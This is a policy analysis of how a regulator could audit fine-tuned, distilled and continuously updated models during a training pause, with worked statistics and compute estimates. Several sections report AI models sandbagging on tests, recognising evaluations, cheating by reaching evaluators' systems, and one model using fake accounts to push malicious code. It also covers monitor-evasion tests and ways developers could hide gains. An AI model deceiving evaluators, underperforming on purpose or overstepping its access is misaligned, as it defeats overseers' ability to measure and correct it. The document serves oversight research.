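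Giving both versions the same tasks roughly halves that margin. Tasks that both versions solve or both fail cancel out, so only tasks with a changed outcome affect the difference. Suppose the outcome changes on 10% of tasks, or 100 tasks. If the versions are equally capable, each change is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the standard error of the difference is √100 = 10 tasks, or 1 point. The 95% margin is about 2 points.

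If the new version solves 65 tasks that the reference failed and fails 35 that the reference solved, the measured gain is 3 percentage points and the true gain is probably between 1 and 5. To apply a limit of 2 points on a capability index, the inspector also has to convert percentage points into index points. If earlier models gained 1.5 percentage points on these tasks for every index point, the limit is 3 percentage points. The measured gain equals that limit, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 3.3 index points.

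The regulator therefore has to decide who bears the uncertainty. This table shows how often a version would pass under three possible rules, with a limit of 3 percentage points and a standard error of 1 percentage point.

| Rule | Passes if the measured gain is | True gain of 0 | True gain of 1 | True gain of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail only if the whole 95% interval is above the limit | 5.0 or less | over 99% | over 99% | 83% |
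| Compare the measured gain with the limit | 3.0 or less | over 99% | 98% | 16% |
| Pass only if the whole 95% interval is below the limit | 1.0 or less | 85% | 52% | 0.2% |

The first rule would let through most versions that exceed the limit by 1 point. The last rule would let through almost none of them, but it also rejects 15% of updates that add nothing and nearly half of those that add 1 point. Using more tasks solves most of this problem. With 5,000 tasks, the margin falls to 0.9 points, and a version with a true gain of 1 point passes the last rule 99% of the time. The regulator could use 1,000 tasks for a first test and 5,000 for doubtful cases.

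The amount of extra computing is small. If a model with 100 billion active parameters processes 100,000 tokens on each of 5,000 tasks, it uses about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of a 10^23 FLOP cap. Writing 5,000 good tasks and keeping them secret is much harder than providing the computing.

The margin depends on how many times each task is attempted and how similar the tasks are. Some of the 100 changed outcomes come from luck, since a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Running the reference twice shows roughly how many outcomes change by luck alone. If luck caused all 100 changes, averaging ten attempts at each task would cut the margin from 2 points to about 0.6. Similar tasks widen the margin. If the 1,000 tasks came from 100 software projects, ten from each, and the results within a project had a correlation of 0.2, the margin would grow to 3.3 points.

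An inspector who compares each version only with the one before it can also miss gains that build up over many small runs. If ten runs each add half a point, the model gains 5 points, but under the middle rule there is a 94% chance that all ten pass. The tenth version would very probably fail if it were compared with the original reference.

Repeated submissions cause a similar problem. A version that is truly 4 points better has a 16% chance of passing the middle rule. If the developer submits five nearly identical versions and the inspector tests each on fresh tasks, the chance that at least one passes is 58%. Under the strictest rule, that chance is less than 1%. The regulator should also require the developer to register every submission, so that the inspector can pool the results of nearly identical versions.

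### What to measure

An overall index is the natural starting point. Lifland and colleagues suggest adjusting compute limits using a single measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private benchmarks to make the measure harder to game. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reference note on the method, explains that the method can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks, so an inspector wouldn't need to run them all. The regulator should freeze the list of benchmarks and their estimated difficulties during the pause. Otherwise, a routine recalculation could change a model's score even if the model had no further training.

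An average score can hide a large gain in one dangerous skill, so dangerous skills need their own tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. For a before-and-after audit, one group would use the reference version and another the new version. Such trials are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to save them for versions that score higher than the reference on cheaper tests.

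The cheaper tests for dangerous skills often have few tasks. Suppose the reference model solves 5 of 50 tasks, the new version solves 8, and their results differ on five tasks. The gain is 6 percentage points, but the margin of error is nearly 9, so no statistical rule can settle that case. The regulator could instead list a few critical tasks in advance and send any version that newly solves one of them to expert review.

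Skill at AI research also needs its own test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that public models were improving quickly at AI research and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

Finally, the inspector should look for spillover, meaning changes in subjects the training was not meant to affect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. An inspector who tested the insurer's model only on claims would miss a change like that, as well as any improvement in the model's ability to break into computers.

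### Kaplan's three measures

Kaplan wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. A limit on pretraining loss would not be enough to do that, because it misses the effects of RL. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan would combine three measures: a capability score measured after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is accelerating AI research. Outside auditors embedded in the companies would check the figures for models that the public can't use.

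The capability score and the test of evasion can both be used in a before-and-after audit. To test evasion, an inspector can give each version ordinary jobs along with a forbidden side task, and have a separate monitor, usually another language model, review what it does. If the monitor catches the reference version in 90 out of 100 attempts and the new version in 80, the drop is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The inspector would need several hundred attempts to be confident of a change that size.

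The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, has tracked the properties that make those models easy to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected, which is a good reason to include this measure. A pause meant to give oversight time to catch up should arguably allow no decline in these properties, even in a version that passes the capability test.

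AI's contribution to research describes a company rather than a model, so an inspector could not use it to judge one fine-tuning run. Anthropic's policy sets one threshold at twice the earlier pace of progress, if automation of research is a plausible main cause. The company takes its baseline from the fastest progress it saw over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much.

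Even for a whole company, estimates of how much progress has sped up are rough. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's outside assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The interval ran from about 1.3 to 3 times, with the threshold of 2 in the middle. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it already has.

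Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a more direct figure, the share of research and development that AI leads. Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its own models, that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. A regulator could use such changes to decide whether to tighten the whole pause.

Outsiders may not be able to check the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions. For a capability cap, the regulator could require publication of the measured difference, its margin and the decision, none of which would reveal how to train a model.

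### When current rules require a new evaluation

Existing frameworks were written for companies that go on improving their models, so they tolerate much more change between evaluations than a pause could.

Anthropic's own triggers now depend less on fixed rules. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly because the shorter interval led to rushed elicitation. In February 2026, it said it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model "clearly exceeding" Claude Opus 4.5. This resembles a reference checkpoint, but Anthropic did not define "clearly exceeding" numerically.

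Anthropic's current policy relies on Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models, with updates between reports for individual models. For the industry as a whole, it suggests one analysis might cover a broad category of models, so each release would not need a new one. A shared analysis saves a lot of repeated work in normal times, but under a pause it would leave small updates unexamined, and their effects could add up.

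Developers can sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory must update its report on a model if further post-training materially changes what the model can do. If the change is deliberate, the company must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. The most capable models need an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

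The code also contains a before-and-after comparison. A model can qualify for lighter treatment as "similarly safe or safer" if, among other conditions, it scores no higher than a reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The code does not quantify "negligible". With 1,000 tasks, the margin of error could be 2 points or 4, depending only on whether the company tests both models on the same tasks.

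Testing every six months is too infrequent for a cap of 2 index points, because a developer improving at Ivanov's rate would reach the cap in about three and a half months. The state laws' standard of a "substantially modified version" is no better, since each company decides what is substantial. Testing after every 10^22 FLOP and again before use, as in the combined rule above, avoids both problems, as long as use by the developer's own staff counts as use.

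### Worn-out tests, leaked tasks and unequal effort

A benchmark stops being useful for this purpose well before models score 100%. If the reference solves 97% of the tasks, no version can gain more than 3 points. In the statistical model behind the Epoch index, a task that the reference solves 97% of the time also gives only about a ninth as much information about a small change in ability as one it solves half the time. The index puts models and benchmarks on the same scale, so an inspector can see which benchmarks have become too easy and replace them before the pause begins.

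If the inspector tests a model on the developer's own machines, the developer can record the secret tasks and train on them later. The inspector should either use machines that the developer can't read or retire the tasks afterward. Retiring tasks doesn't prevent a comparison, because the inspector can run the reference model on the new tasks too. Public benchmarks can still help show whether a model was trained on test questions. If a version gains 8 points on a public test and 1 point on a private test of the same skill, its training data probably included the public questions or close copies.

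Unequal elicitation is harder to spot because it may be accidental. When Anthropic reviewed its first year of evaluations, it found that some had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Under a cap, the developer would have a reason to elicit the reference more thoroughly than the new version. It could also hide a large gain by choosing which software ran each model. Cursor's and Moonshot's scores for Kimi K2.5 differed by 7.9 points on the same test, nearly four times the 2-point margin in the worked example. The inspector therefore has to elicit both versions personally.

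Cheating can make a score too high. AISI built a monitor to find cheating in its capability tests, and treats the number of cases it found as a minimum. In one cyber test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. An inspector who counts cheated tasks as solved will overstate the gain in ability. It's better to score them separately, since the regulator would want to know if a version cheats more than the reference.

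### Models that recognise a test

Tests of behavior, such as the one for evading monitors, rely on a model acting the same way in a test as in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An inspector who sees good behavior from it therefore has little evidence of how it acts when it doesn't suspect a test, though the figure does not show that suspecting a test changed its behavior.

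A before-and-after comparison can mislead an inspector if fine-tuning makes the model more likely to suspect a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and in 1% when it does. Before fine-tuning, it suspects a test in 40% of the inspector's cases, so the inspector measures a misbehavior rate of 6.4%. Fine-tuning raises that 40% to 96% and changes nothing else. The measured rate falls to about 1.4%, which makes the new version look far safer.

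During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

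An inspector can at least record how often each version mentions a possible test and compare behavior in the cases where neither does. If such mentions appeared in 96% of cases, only 40 of 1,000 would remain, too few to measure a rare behavior. Tests built from real customer work should be harder to recognize as tests, but customers would have to agree to the use of their records.

Bad behavior in a test remains informative even if the model believed nothing in it was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure.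 Auditors should therefore still count a failure when the model suspected a test, although that suspicion can make a pass less convincing.

### Models that underperform

A model could also hide its ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI has found that models can sometimes do this when prompted, but by December 2025 it had no evidence of a model doing so spontaneously. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but acknowledged that these capabilities may be stronger, and awareness of evaluations more common, than it believes.

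A capability cap also gives developers a reason to make a model underperform on tests. A developer whose new version is over the limit could train it to fail certain kinds of test question, and it would then test under the limit without itself intending to deceive.

Detecting deliberate underperformance from outside is difficult. AISI ran a game in 2025 to compare ten detection methods. One team trained some of a group of models to underperform, and a second team couldn't reliably identify which ones. Tests of the models' answers failed when a model imitated a weaker one convincingly. Extra training was the most effective way to recover the hidden ability, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore full performance. But training also improved some of the models that had not been made to underperform, so a higher score afterward did not prove that a model had been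 underperforming.

That weakness matters less in a pause, because the inspector needs to know how capable the new version is and doesn't have to prove that anyone hid anything. The inspector can give the reference and the new version the same extra training, then test both again. Suppose the reference scores 60% before the extra training and 63% after it, while the new version goes from 61% to 70%. The gap has grown from 1 point to 7. The new version should fail whether the developer concealed the ability or never brought it out, because anyone who obtained the weights could bring it out with the same small effort.

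Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on a hundred demonstrations of 10,000 tokens each takes only about 6 × 10^17 FLOP. The pause has to permit this training explicitly, on machines that the inspector controls, and require the inspector to delete the improved copies.

This method works best where people can write correct demonstrations. For research problems that no human can solve, the inspector would have to use RL and hope that the model sometimes succeeds. If the model deliberately never tried its best approach, RL would have nothing to reinforce, and the inspector would not detect the model's ability.

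## Distillation and synthetic data from a paused model

A before-and-after test compares versions of one model, but a developer could leave that model untouched and train a different one on its output. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. Synthetic data is training text written by a model.

Most distillation makes products cheaper by training a small model to reproduce part of a large model's ability. This only spreads abilities that existed before the pause. But a developer can also let a paused model use far more compute than usual on each answer, keep the best answers, and train a successor to write equally good ones quickly. That successor could advance the frontier even though the paused model's weights never change.

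### Three ways to learn from a teacher

The student can learn from the teacher's full output probabilities. Suppose that at one point in a text the teacher gives "Paris" a probability of 70%, "Lyon" 20% and "Nice" 10%, while the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this sum over all possible tokens:

loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

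The loss is 0.89 here and would fall to 0.80, its minimum, if the student matched the teacher exactly. The student learns from this one position that Lyon is a better guess than Nice, which a single word of text would not show. A developer can easily train a student this way with its own models, but outsiders usually can't, because commercial services return mainly text.

Training a student model on a teacher model's written answers requires only the text, so it works through any chat service. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the student copies the teacher's mistakes along with its skills.

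A grader can remove many of those mistakes. If a teacher has a 40% chance of solving a problem, ten attempts will almost always include a correct one. The developer trains the student on only the correct attempts, which is how the student can outperform its teacher. This filtering works best where a program can check the answer.

### What 800,000 answers did for a small model

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) contains a well-documented, though now old, example of distillation. DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 write several answers to each reasoning problem and kept about 600,000 that were correct and readable. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on the whole set and did no RL on them.

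If each of the 800,000 samples has 5,000 tokens, one pass through the set with a 32-billion-parameter student takes:

6 × 32 × 10^9 × 4 × 10^9 ≈ 8 × 10^20 FLOP

DeepSeek made two or three passes over the data, so training the student took at most about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP. That is less than a quarter of the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would require a report. Creating the data took 5,000 chip-hours, or roughly 0.9 to 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP at 5% to 20% utilisation. Together, the two steps took at most about 5.9 × 10^21 FLOP, which is still below the reporting threshold.

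The table compares the students with their teacher on a mathematics contest (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
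| The same 32-billion base after large-scale RL | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The larger student came within about 7 points of R1 in mathematics and scored 25 points higher than the same base model trained with RL. That RL run lasted more than 10,000 steps of 512 rollouts each. If its rollouts also averaged 5,000 tokens, it used about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, ten times as much as one pass of distillation. The smallest student had learned narrow skills, beating GPT-4o at mathematics but doing much worse at science and programming.

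Later work made distillation more efficient. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3, from May 2025, compares two ways to improve an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's answers. RL raised its AIME 2024 score from 55.0 to 67.6 and took 17,920 chip-hours. Having the model write its own answers and training it to match the teacher's probabilities for each token instead raised the score to 74.4 and took 1,800 chip-hours. A rule that defined RL by its graders and rewards might miss this second method, even though the student learns from its own answers, as in RL.

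DeepSeek also fine-tuned a fresh copy of R1's base model, which is as large as the teacher, on its 800,000 samples. The resulting model solved 33.2% of hard LiveCodeBench problems and 81.4% of medium ones, compared with 30.4% and 81.8% for the version that had written the reasoning answers. Differences this small could be noise, and the samples included extra data on software work. One round of distillation seems to have produced a model about as good as the teacher and ready for more RL.

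### Repeating the process

In principle, many rounds could take a model much further. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, describes a loop called iterated distillation and amplification:

1. Amplify the model by giving it much more inference compute for each task.
2. Train a new model to match the amplified performance without the extra compute.
3. Amplify the new model, and repeat.

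DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way, starting from an untrained network. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself and called the network thousands of times per move to search ahead. Training then adjusted the network to pick the search's move without searching, which improved the next round's search. After 72 hours, the program won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, its rating was 5,185 with search. Without search, its rating was 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

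Nearly all the compute went into the search. *Training Compute Thresholds*, in a 2025 version written for the European Commission's research centre, puts the search at about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move and training on that move at 10^11. A rule that counted only weight updates would have recorded less than 0.2% of the total compute.

Most tasks people give a language model have no outcome as unambiguous as winning a game of Go. Ord warns that the loop might plateau quickly, need a larger model at each step, take years of engineering, or work only in fields such as mathematics and programming. He notes reports that OpenAI trained o3 on data from many runs of o1, which would amount to one round of the loop. But as of October 2025 he had not seen any laboratory use the full method successfully on language models. He also worries that a company could secretly complete several rounds before outsiders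 saw any of the resulting models. He proposes that companies disclose their systems' current capabilities and their near-term plans to improve them.

### How far extra inference can replace training

The loop depends on how much a model improves when it uses more compute on an answer. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) examined this during a fellowship at MIRI in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, grouping public benchmark results by the models' training compute. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, one group needed 1.6 million tokens, while a group with ten times the training compute needed about 111,000. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much inference, or 1.4 orders of magnitude more, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders. Both figures fall within an earlier estimate by Villalobos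 and Atkinson of one to two orders.

Returns to additional tokens diminished in every period studied, and scores eventually stopped rising. Models with more training compute did better at any token budget. This suggests that using more tokens can't improve a paused model's results indefinitely, although the largest useful budget has generally grown over time.

The evidence that companies are running the loop is only circumstantial. Developers increasingly train smaller models on more text than would be optimal for training alone, which makes answers cheaper to generate. The cost of reaching a given score on a standard set of benchmarks has fallen by a median of 73 times a year, though other ways of averaging give figures from 27 to 32,000. Both trends would help a developer produce expensive synthetic data, but customers also want cheap answers, so both would probably exist without the loop.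 The analysis leaves out repeated sampling with filtering, the method DeepSeek used. Using a grader might therefore raise the ceiling above what these results imply.

How many rounds of distillation a pause allows depends heavily on whether its compute cap counts generating the data as well as training on it. Suppose a paused model with 100 billion active parameters normally writes 10,000 tokens per answer, and its developer allows 25 times as many. Generating 800,000 answers takes 4 × 10^22 FLOP. Training a successor of the same size on 10,000-token versions of them takes another 5 × 10^21. If both count, the developer can complete two rounds under a cap of 10^23 FLOP. If only the training counts, it can complete 20, each too small to report. If the successor kept the whole benefit of the longer answers, each round might be worth up to a tenfold increase in training compute. Nobody has shown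 that it would, and DeepSeek's single round gained very little.

### What the law counts

The European Commission's guidelines explain how to count synthetic data, which the EU's AI Act includes in cumulative training compute. If the data are not publicly accessible, a developer should count all the computing that generated them, including for samples it threw away. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts all 100. It need not count:

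- the generation of synthetic data that anyone can access;
- experiments in synthetic data that fail and whose results it discards;
- the training of the teacher.

The student's total would therefore include the compute used to generate R1's answers, but not the about 6 × 10^23 FLOP that DeepSeek used for R1's RL. The two other exclusions would cause problems in a pause. A developer near a cap could call a batch of rejected answers a failed experiment and leave out the compute used to generate them. It could also publish its synthetic data and subtract that compute, which would reward it for giving the data to everyone else.

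The study for the Commission's research centre would instead count a teacher's computing when the teacher supplies probabilities during training, but not when it writes text that other developers could reuse. The study acknowledges that this conflicts with the Act's mention of synthetic data. It also notes that it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains model-written text, let alone which model wrote it, so an inspector would need the generation logs.

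The RAISE Act's former distillation clause applied only if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden. DeepSeek estimates that its 800,000 samples cost $10,000 to create, so a model distilled from a frontier model in a similar way would have fallen far below that threshold. The Act also defined distillation as training a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities", which would have excluded a successor that was larger or clearly better. New York has since dropped the clause, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms, so a distilled model will count as a frontier model only if its own training passes 10^26 operations.

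### Distillation by outsiders

A company that stops training but keeps selling access to its model can still help other developers improve their models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is 20 times the number of samples in DeepSeek's R1 set, though some of the exchanges may have been useless for training. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee that month. Both complaints come from competitors, and they do not show how much the accused developers' models improved.

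Volume alone won't reveal a careful buyer. The R1 set held about 4 billion tokens, which is 0.13% of the 3 trillion that paying customers received in the invented month of records above. At $10 per million tokens, a purchase that size would cost $40,000.

The seller can hide its model's reasoning, limit heavy use and look for groups of accounts that send similar questions, but these measures also inconvenience honest customers. Some customers need to read the reasoning to check an answer, and a company that processes a million documents overnight may look much like one that is collecting training data. A pause by a single company therefore lets its competitors catch up faster than they could alone, because they can train on the paused model's outputs. If competitors are under the same pause, the student models they train this way fall under the same rules, but the training runs are small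 enough to hide.

### Possible rules

| Rule | What it restrains | What it misses | Cost to product work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the compute that generated the data | Long searches and heavy filtering | Cheap students | Records of generation, and less room under the cap |
| Count the teacher's training too | Nearly every student of a frontier model | Students whose teacher nobody can identify | The loss of most small models made from large ones |
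| Ban training a successor on the paused model's outputs | The loop | Small students, and outsiders if the ban binds only the developer | Possibly all RL, and much routine fine-tuning |
| Permit only students weaker than the teacher | Students that advance the frontier | The spread of existing abilities | A test for each student, and the loss of some that beat the teacher at one job |

Counting the teacher's training toward a student's compute is too blunt. R1's RL alone would put every student six times over a cap of 10^23 FLOP, even one small enough to run on a phone. The rule would also count the same training again for each new student. Pistillo and Villalobos's milder alternative is a threshold ten times lower for students, which here would be 10^22 FLOP. The 32-billion-parameter student would fit under that, even counting the compute used to generate its data.

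A ban on successors has the right target but is hard to word. RL trains a model on its own outputs, so a literal ban would stop every RL run that the pause permits. It would also cover the model-written examples that developers use to teach translation, formatting and other routine skills. The drafter would have to define a successor by its capabilities, so the ban would still depend on a capability test.

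Permitting only students weaker than their teacher does the least damage to products. The two R1 students in the table would pass on all three benchmarks. But the rule has to specify how much computation the teacher may use in the comparison. Each new AlphaGo Zero network was weaker than the search that taught it, though stronger than the previous network. If an inspector compared each student with its teacher's performance at maximum computation, every round of such a loop would pass. The audit procedure for fine-tuned versions avoids this problem because it gives both models equal token budgets and always uses the original reference checkpoint.

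A workable combination would count generation, including discarded answers, and apply the capability check to students as it applies to fine-tuned versions. Small students far below the frontier would need no test under the exemption already proposed. A student close to the frontier could exceed the reference only by the same 2-point allowance, so a supplier could still sell a cheap model slightly better than its teacher at processing claims. The separate limits on dangerous skills matter more for students than for other models, because a student can be weaker than its teacher on every test and still give people who could never have run the teacher the ability to break into computers, especially if its developer releases the weights.

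## Updating deployed models during a pause

A developer can come out of a pause with a better product without training a successor, by making small daily changes to the model it already sells. Some of these changes alter the weights, while others alter only the text and tools that the model works with.

### How a model changes after release

| Kind of change | How it works | Do the weights change? |
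|---|---|---|
| Scheduled refresh | The developer post-trains a new version and releases it every few weeks or months | Yes |
| RL on user feedback | Users' reactions provide the scores | Yes, several times a day in some products |
| Continued pretraining | The model trains on new text, such as recent court rulings | Yes |
| Learning while answering | Software adjusts some weights to suit one input or conversation | Yes, often only temporarily |
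| Memory outside the weights | Software saves notes, documents or past attempts and adds them to the model's input | No |

In the ordinary sense of the word, everything in the table except memory is training. The definition should also cover adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains and stores apart from the main model. Otherwise a developer could train an adapter and say that the model itself had not changed.

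Developers routinely refresh deployed models on a schedule. Willison (2025) notes that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had five major updates in roughly its first year. RL on user feedback can update models much faster, and Cursor has published accounts of two such systems.

The older system trains Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when p is above 0.25. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

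Cursor updates its coding agent, Composer, on a slower cycle of about five hours. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights and tests the result, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

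This kind of training needs no simulated environment or reward model. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of the Tab system, in which an editor plugin reports whether the user pressed Tab within ten seconds. An inspector who searched only for environments and graders could miss this training.

Models that update their weights while answering are the hardest case to classify. Some methods discard the changed weights after each input, so nothing carries over from one customer to the next, and it seems reasonable to treat them as inference. But *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) cites methods that train on attempts at one target problem. A developer could do a very large RL run on a single valuable problem, keep the solution and delete the weights. An exemption for temporary changes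 therefore needs a limit, perhaps 10^18 FLOP per conversation, which would let a model with 100 billion active parameters train on about 1.7 million tokens.

### Memory, tools and prompts

Memory can improve an agent more than training does. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave a 9-billion-parameter model 109 tasks in four settings, including a code repository and a database. The model worked on the tasks one after another and could learn from earlier ones, but it was scored only on its first attempts at each new task.

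| What the model kept from earlier tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weight changes from RL | 37.0% |
| Past attempts, added to its input | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Using memory with the model's weights frozen produced 90% of the gain from combining memory with RL. But with memory alone, the model often submitted a database query without testing it first, and adding RL restored much of that checking. The experiment used one small model, so the proportions may differ for frontier models.

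A ban on training would not affect these gains, but their size for the best models is uncertain. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the first half of 2026 on sequences of related tasks. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in its input, achieved 25.4% of the improvement that experience could have brought. ACE, a dedicated memory system, achieved 8.6% and cost the most to run. Newer models may do better, but a model's input has limited room, and *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) warns that stores of saved documents fill up with outdated and low-quality entries.

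I would leave memory, tools and prompts out of the definition of training. Otherwise the pause would prohibit a company from saving its customers' documents or correcting an instruction. An inspector testing a new version against the reference checkpoint should give both the same memory, so that the comparison measures only what training added. The regulator can separately test the whole product for dangerous skills, since a good memory helps an intruder as much as better weights do.

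A pause rule has to cover an agent's memory once a developer trains on it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that agents store experience as text and then write repeatedly verified patterns into the weights. *Cortex* (2026) studies how to move context into weights this way. The saved text would fall outside the rule, but training the model on it would be ordinary fine-tuning.

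### Why limits on single runs fail

If each daily update to a model uses 10^21 FLOP, or 1% of a 10^23 FLOP cap, the updates add up to 10^23 FLOP in 100 days. MIRI's draft treaty does not keep a running total, so a developer could make an update of 9 × 10^21 FLOP every day without having to report any of them. Over a year, these updates would add up to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than five times the RL compute of DeepSeek-R1.

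This could happen in ordinary product work, as Composer's cycle shows. If a model with 32 billion active parameters, the size of Composer 2, trains on 2 billion tokens of user interactions per cycle, each cycle takes about 5 × 10^20 FLOP by the counting rule above. At one cycle every five hours, the total passes 10^23 FLOP after about 41 days. The real figure depends on how many of the tokens Cursor uses for training.

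A live feedback system also has no natural end, so the developer could define a "run" as a month, a day or one update.

### Running totals, a fixed reference and expiry dates

The combined rule above already includes a running total of compute for the whole pause. In a long pause, a developer that used 10^21 FLOP a day would have nothing left for repairs after day 100. The regulator could hold back a tenth of the allowance for urgent fixes. That tenth would be enough to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on about 17 billion tokens.

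If the pause lasts for years, the allowance will probably have to renew. It should then apply to any 365 consecutive days rather than to each calendar year, because a developer could otherwise use one full allowance in December and another in January.

A renewed compute allowance must not bring a new capability allowance, so the inspector should keep comparing each version with the original reference checkpoint. At Ivanov's rate, a model gains only about 0.13 index points a week, well within the 5,000-task test's margin of about 0.6, so comparing each version with the previous week's would show nothing unusual all year.

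Each permission to update a deployed model should name the starting version, the purpose, the data and the compute, and it should expire after perhaps 90 days. The model could then stay in service, but further updates would need a new permission. Unused compute should expire too, because training methods improve and the same compute would produce a more capable model a year later. Past approvals also go out of date when the weights change. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls lost certification the main drawback of updating a deployed model, since every benchmark report, security review and outside approval refers to one exact set of weights.

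These remedies conflict with live RL. The combined rule requires a capability test before anyone uses a new version of a model near the frontier, but Cursor's method depends on users trying each version within hours. If each test used even 1,000 fresh tasks, someone would have to write nearly 5,000 a day. Cursor already tests every Composer version for significant regressions before release, but in a pause the test would also have to catch improvements.

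For models near the frontier, I would allow one routine release a month, even though this would end live RL. The drawback is that once the model in training differs from the one customers use, their feedback is about outdated behavior, and Jackson and colleagues warn that training on it makes over-optimisation more likely. Developers whose models are far enough behind the frontier to be exempt from the capability test could continue live RL within the running total. Cursor Tab might well qualify, but Composer probably would not.

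### Separating maintenance from new ability

Some updates should plainly be possible during a pause, and developers can make many of them without training.

| Update | Option without training | How training could add ability |
|---|---|---|
| Security fix | Filter inputs and outputs, restrict tools, or return to an earlier version | Learning to recognise an attack may help a model carry one out |
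| Corrected refusal | Change the instructions | The model may start doing dangerous tasks that it used to refuse |
| New facts | Add documents to the model's input | New technical knowledge can make a model better at a dangerous task |

**New facts** are the easiest to separate. If a developer writes 24 examples of 100 tokens for each of 500 changed facts, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on them once takes about 7 × 10^17 FLOP. A monthly update of this size would add very little to the running total of training compute.

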